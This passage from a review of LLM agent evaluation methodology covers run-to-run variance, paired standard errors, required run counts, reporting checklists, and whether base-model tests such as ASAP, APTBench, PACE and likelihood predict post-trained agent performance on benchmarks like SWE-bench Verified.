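A scores 35% and B scores 38%. An evaluator who knows only these two scores has to combine their standard errors, which gives $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 3.0$ points for the difference. With the results for each task, the evaluator can subtract A's result from B's on every task and use the spread of those differences:

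$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_{B,i} - s_{A,i})}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{500}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for B's lead is then −1 to +7 points, so B may not be better. Many of the models' 105 disagreements could be luck, since MiMo's results imply that two runs of the same model would disagree on about 17.6% of tasks, or 88 of 500.

Repeating the runs removes much of that luck. If A and B are each as random as MiMo, the standard errors for the difference are:

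| | One run per model (points) | Eight runs per model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the two overall scores | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| From the paired results | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With paired results and eight runs, a three-point lead is clear evidence that B is better. Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs, but it does require per-task results, which many reports omit.

For example, MiMo leads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 3.5 points with SWE-agent. Randomness within runs gives that gap a standard error of about 0.7 points, so MiMo is almost certainly better on these 500 tasks in that scaffold. But in OpenHands, another scaffold, Qwen leads by 1.7 points, about two and a half standard errors. Rerunning the models in SWE-agent alone would not have revealed this reversal, because those runs all use the same scaffold.

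An older study, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), also shows the benefit of shared questions. Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting values. With option-text scoring, the copies' MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, while the 95% interval for a single copy extended 0.79 points to each side. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the figures were 1.1 and 4.0 points. The scores varied less between copies than the single-copy intervals suggest because all the copies answered the same questions. Madaan and colleagues suggest that developers use the standard deviation between copies to judge whether a change in the training data helped.

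Run-to-run noise can still hide a small improvement. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* reports that an internal base model's Pass@1 rose by 1.10 points between the middle and the end of its fourth pretraining stage. If this model's scores vary between runs as much as the other models' do, the standard error of this gain is about 0.65 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The 4.35-point gain during the third stage is far too large to be due to chance.

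### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three post-trained models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, ten times each, on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of each setup's ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

They trace this to the kind of cascade that Laban and colleagues found in conversations. On one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then wrote that it would search for a class, and the other that it would check the source code. The first searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

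If the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$, the number of runs each model needs to detect a true gap of $\Delta$ is about

$$N = 2 \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2 \sigma^2.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For a two-point gap and a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, this is $2 \times 1.4^2 \times 2.25 \approx 8.8$, so nine runs. Halving the gap quadruples the number:

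| True gap | Runs per model, $\sigma = 0.7$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These figures apply to a fixed set of tasks. Miller estimates that a test needs about 970 questions to detect a three-point gap between two models on similar questions in general, even if repeated runs give identical results. The estimate rests on reasonable assumptions about how the models' results vary across questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, has 89.

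Public rankings use fewer runs than the table calls for. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five attempts per task and that DeepSWE, a newer coding test, uses four. If agents are as random on Terminal-Bench as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was in ASAP, two agents with five attempts per task have to differ by about 3.4 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

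Many published gaps between methods are small. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or code. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench, partly because these methods produce a different agent each time they run. With one run per method, an evaluator would correctly pick the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

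A large, repeatable gap can still come from a fault in the test, and more runs only make such a gap look more certain. Zeng and colleagues examined the biggest reported gains and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. The sentence typically exploited a weakness in the scoring, such as a grader that accepts only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

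### The settings a report has to state

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described its own evaluation. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks, including MMLU, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models.

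The ratings are rough because one person made them in a single pass. The audit gave SWE-bench half marks for its decoding settings, although the SWE-bench paper specifies greedy decoding and one attempt per task, which meets the audit's written standard for full marks.

Some details missing from a report can change a score by more than the gap between two models. The research group Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. An open model's score also depends on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut answers short or return errors. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120B on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model, and it scored the same at all three levels.

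The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several attempts per item, a measure of uncertainty, and a record of the model version, host, code version and settings. It also recommends tuning prompts on different items from those in the final score. Combined with the audit's list and the effects measured in the experiments on examples, parsing and decoding, this gives the following minimum:

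| Part of the evaluation | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host, serving program and date of the run |
| Test | Version, which items ran, and which items the evaluator left out |
| Prompt | Full text, in-context examples in order, source of any reference prefix, and items used for tuning |
| Decoding | Temperature, top-p, other sampling rules and their order, token limit and reasoning effort |
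| Scaffold | Name and version, tools, step and time limits, retries and hints |
| Environment | Internet access, and a fingerprint of the software image (a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different one) |
| Scoring | Rule, version of the parser or checker, share of unreadable outputs and how they count |
| Repetition | Runs per item, and whether the score is an average, Pass@k or success in all runs |
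| Uncertainty | Standard error, whether it covers the choice of items, and the result of every run on every item |
| Cost | Tokens, running time and price |

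## Whether the adapted tests predict performance as an agent

A developer who tests a base model usually wants to know how well the finished product will work as an agent, but post-training can change performance a great deal. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on Cursor's own test of coding tasks and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Both agents started from the same base model, so no single score for that base model could have predicted both results.

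A test of base models can still be useful if it puts them in roughly the right order. Researchers check this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ compares only the rankings. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

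### MMLU, APTBench and SWE-bench Verified

Qin and colleagues used published scores for twelve models to compare each base version's results on general tests with its post-trained version's results on agent tests. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned about 30 points. Tests of school maths (GSM8K) and short coding problems (EvalPlus) predicted SWE-bench Verified scores no better. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models that scored above 92 on GSM8K.

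Most of the correlations between general tests and agent tests were negative, but this probably doesn't mean that knowledge makes a model a worse agent. With twelve models, r would fall between −0.58 and 0.58 about 95% of the time even if there were no real relationship.

The MMLU scores are also too close together to be very informative. They range only from 86 to 88 and come from the developers' own reports. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU, their scores for most open models differed from the published ones by up to 1.8 points, which is nearly that whole range. If the comparison had included models with MMLU scores of 40 or 50, the correlation would almost certainly have been higher, since such models rarely make good agents. MMLU can't rank strong models, though it can probably separate them from weak ones.

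Qin and colleagues report that APTBench, which turns steps from agent trajectories into short questions, has a much stronger positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified than MMLU does, with low p-values. But some of the twelve models have no public base version, and only six have published APTBench scores. The MMLU and APTBench correlations therefore come from different groups of models.

With six models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. A measured correlation of 0.9 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.33 to 0.99. Reliably distinguishing a true correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.5 would take about 22 models per test.

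The correlation became stronger when Qin and colleagues left out the tasks with very long prompts. They suggest that some models handle long prompts badly. But one of the omitted tasks is the one on which GLM-4.5 scored 0.00%, almost certainly because of a fault in the evaluation. This table recalculates the software averages without the two long bug-fixing tasks:

| Base model | All eight tasks (%) | Without the two long tasks (%) |
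|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 52.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 40.3 | 48.1 |

Removing the faulty score moves GLM-4.5 from last place to well ahead of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its post-trained version is one of the best of the twelve on SWE-bench Verified, so the two tests then agree more closely. At least part of the improvement is probably unrelated to long prompts.

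Two other details make the correlation harder to interpret. The web-research half of APTBench also correlates strongly with SWE-bench Verified, although it involves no bug fixing, so both halves may just reflect a model's general ability. The patch questions in the software half also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is part of the same collection of GitHub problems as SWE-bench Verified, so a model that has memorised public fixes would do well on both. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory.

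### Nine checkpoints of one model

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, the source of ASAP's log-continuation method, has eight authors, all of whom also worked on APTBench, so the two papers are not independent checks on each other.

The paper used ASAP to evaluate an internal 30-billion-parameter model at nine checkpoints across five stages of pretraining. The model's Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified was 10.15% at the end of the second stage, 27.30% after the third, 29.95% after the fourth and 30.65% after the fifth.

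The third stage added agent trajectories to the training data, but it also lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Either change could explain much of the jump. The second-stage model had to handle prompts longer than any it had trained on, using a technique that extends the length of text a model can process. In ASAP, the output of a single command can be up to 100,000 characters long. Training one version of the third stage with only the longer texts and another with only the trajectories would separate the two effects.

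*Youtu-LLM* (2025), also from Tencent's Youtu lab, gives some evidence that training on trajectories helps. The lab trained a two-billion-parameter model on data that included 200 billion tokens of trajectories. The model beat others of similar size on agent tests, but it also differed from them in design and other training data.

ASAP's clearest advantage over conventional tests appears within training stages. The table shows how much each score changed over the last third of a stage. The conventional score averages tests of knowledge, maths, reasoning and code, including MMLU.

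| Stage | New in this stage | Change in ASAP Pass@1 (points) | Change in conventional score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General training | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Better text, questions and answers, instructions | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | Agent trajectories, longer texts | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | Still longer texts | +1.10 | −0.13 |

In the second stage the conventional score rose more than ASAP's did. The training data in that stage suited the conventional tests, and ASAP's gain of 0.73 points is small enough to be noise. The gain in the fourth stage could also be noise, so the first and third stages are the main evidence that ASAP detects progress the conventional tests miss.

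In the recorded runs, the share of turns that the parser could read rose from 88.8% to 99.4% between the first and second stages, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.8% to 97.1%. By then the model had learned to use the interface, but only 36.3% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code. After the third stage, 63.9% did, and the share of those patches that solved the task rose from about 28% to 43%.

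A conventional score can't give a developer this kind of detail. But the paper doesn't report post-training any of the nine checkpoints. Its results show that ASAP scores respond to changes in pretraining, but not whether a checkpoint with a higher score would become a better agent.

### Changing the scaffold or the task

An ASAP score depends on the scaffold that runs the model's commands. The same paper ran six base models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and also on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions. The table shows Pass@1:

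| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent (%) | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | BrowseComp-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

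The two scaffolds rank the six models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.89. Only two pairs of neighbours swap places. Unrelated rankings would agree this well only about 2% of the time. The SWE-agent ranking agrees even better with the rankings on the other two tests (ρ = 0.94 for each), although those tests involve different work. ASAP therefore seems to measure something general about these models.

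The scores are much less stable. Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored three points lower. A developer could use these results to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose between the top two.

### The same models after post-training

The paper also compared two of these base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified:

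| Measure | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base (%) | Post-trained (%) | MiMo-V2.5, base (%) | Post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one attempt | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |
| Runs with no patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Runs that ended with a submission | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |

The base models had ASAP's log format, reference steps and hints, while the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent scaffold. The gains therefore don't measure the effect of post-training alone.

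MiMo led Qwen by 3.5 points before post-training and by 24.6 points after it. ASAP in SWE-agent ranked the two models correctly but gave little indication of the size of the gap, and ASAP in OpenHands ranked Qwen slightly ahead.

The base models' failures may have been a better clue. In the 300 runs examined for each model, base MiMo often explored the project without editing it, but 63.3% of the patches it produced were correct, compared with 43.6% for base Qwen. Post-training almost eliminated MiMo's empty patches, and its success rate then rose far above Qwen's. A failure to start editing may be easier to fix in post-training than a tendency to write wrong patches. Two models are too few to establish this, but a developer with several base models could test it.

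Developers post-train their models differently, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gap comes from the base model. A small experiment in the same paper removed this problem by fine-tuning four base models on the same 70,000 examples. Each fine-tuned model then attempted all 500 tasks three times in SWE-agent.

| Model | Base, with ASAP (%) | After the same fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
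|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | +3.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | +12.22 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | +11.58 |

The four models rank in the same order before and after post-training, and Pearson's r from these figures is about 0.97. This is the most direct evidence that an ASAP score carries over to the post-trained model. But four models would rank in the same order by chance one time in 24, and the bottom two are nearly tied. The paper treats the result as a consistency check, not as proof that ASAP predicts post-trained performance.

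Fine-tuning also more than doubled the scores of the two weakest models but barely helped the other two. A very low ASAP score may therefore partly mean that a model can't yet operate the scaffold.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern on maths tests. Base models with a higher Pass@k generally also had a higher one after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. Maths problems don't involve an environment that responds to the model's actions, so this supports the general idea more than its use for agents.

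### Predicting agent scores from cheap questions

The most useful independent test of cheap questions comes from Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. They work at Carnegie Mellon University and Salesforce, and they asked whether 100 ordinary test items could predict a model's score on an expensive agent test. Their pool of items came from 19 tests without an agent, including MMLU, and held about 59,700 items. For each agent test, the method works roughly as follows:

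1. Run 14 post-trained models on the pool and collect their scores on the agent test.
2. Set one model aside.
3. Choose 100 items on which the other 13 models' results best follow their agent scores, with some preference for items that reveal general differences between models.
4. Fit a formula that turns a model's results on those items into a predicted agent score.
5. Predict the score of the model that was set aside, and repeat the process for each of the 14.

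In its simplest form, the formula is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j x_{m,j},$$

where $x_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s result on item $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that item.

| Agent test | Average error (points) | Spearman's ρ | Pairs of models in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web browsing and tools) | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5 |
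| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images) | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4 |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1 |

These results are good for a test of only 100 short questions. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595 at the prices Song and colleagues list, while 100 items would cost at most about $12, even if they all came from the most expensive test in the pool.

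Predictions for SWE-bench Verified have the smallest error but rank the models least accurately. We would expect this if the 14 models scored close together, because a guess near the average would rarely be far off but the models would be hard to rank.

SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 items chosen for it test whether a model understands images. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models most sharply. Luck may also explain the choice, since with 59,700 items and 13 models, some items will match the agent ranking by accident. Testing each formula on a model that wasn't used to fit it guards against this. But the 14 models include close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a model from an unfamiliar family would be a harder test. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for such models.

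Qin and colleagues found weak correlations for MMLU using each test's overall score, while PACE uses known agent scores to pick individual items, so the two results are compatible. PACE also tests the post-trained model itself. Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor training checkpoints, but they didn't try it on base models, whose agent scores depend on post-training that hasn't happened yet.

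### Predicting from likelihood

A developer can also measure how probable a base model finds a piece of text, which needs no generated answer and no parser. Cursor did this when it chose a base model for Composer 2. The text was Cursor's own private code, which other companies' models can't have seen in training. Its team compared three candidates on this measure and on two other tests:

| Base model | Questions about coding knowledge (%, higher is better) | Error in tracking a file through many edits (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood of Cursor's code (millions, lower is better) |
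|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 |

Cursor considered more than likelihood when choosing a model. DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly the best at predicting Cursor's code, but the company chose Kimi K2.5, partly because it ran efficiently on its systems.

Cursor also checked whether likelihood predicts later success. Its team trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better earned more reward in reinforcement learning. The comparison is controlled but has only three data points, all from one model. It supports using likelihood to track one model during training more than to choose between models from different companies.

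*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) similarly uses likelihood, comparing three of DeepSeek's own base models by bits per byte on held-out texts. The newest model had the lowest figure, which DeepSeek takes as a sign that it will be a strong base for further training. DeepSeek mostly compared its own models because commercial interfaces don't allow this test.

Cursor ignored coding-agent tests when it chose a base model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls them "less predictive of final performance" because reinforcement learning can change agent skills drastically. ASAP's premise is nearly the opposite, and its own results partly support both views. Light fine-tuning preserved the ranking of four models, but MiMo's much heavier post-training turned a small lead into a very large one. An ASAP score may therefore predict performance after light post-training fairly well but be a poor guide to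 the gains from months of reinforcement learning.

Likelihood measures how well a model predicts text it didn't write, so it can't show whether the model would get stuck in a loop or fail to submit its work.

### Scores of systems

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) question whether an agent score belongs to a model at all. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, they argue that users choose what to tell an agent, how long to let it run and which model to use, so evaluators should test those choices too. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that it could run. They varied five things: the information in the prompt, whether the agent reasoned in writing, how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer, the time limit, and the size of the language model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task.

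In 42% of the combinations, some of the five runs finished and others didn't. The information in the prompt affected the results more than the time limit or model size did. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

One of the four tasks, a set of 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions from MMLU, shows how much an agent's score can differ from its model's. The language model got 96.7% right when it answered directly, while an older specialist model trained on astronomy got 67.1%. The best strategy was to ignore the specialist, but the agent averaged 68.5% across the runs that finished. It apparently often relied on the specialist for questions that its own model could answer.

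The ranking of the five factors depends on how widely each was varied. The information in the prompt ranged from nothing to a full recipe for the task, while the three language models were all from the Qwen3.5 family and had at least 35 billion parameters. Including a much weaker model would probably have made model size matter more. The six base models in ASAP also kept roughly the same order across scaffolds and tasks, which would be unlikely if scores depended mainly on the system.

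The choice of scaffold matters most when comparing models with similar scores. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's scaffold, while its developer reports 73.0%. A base model's single few-shot score can't predict both figures, so a developer who wants a useful forecast must first choose the finished agent's scaffold, prompt and time limit.
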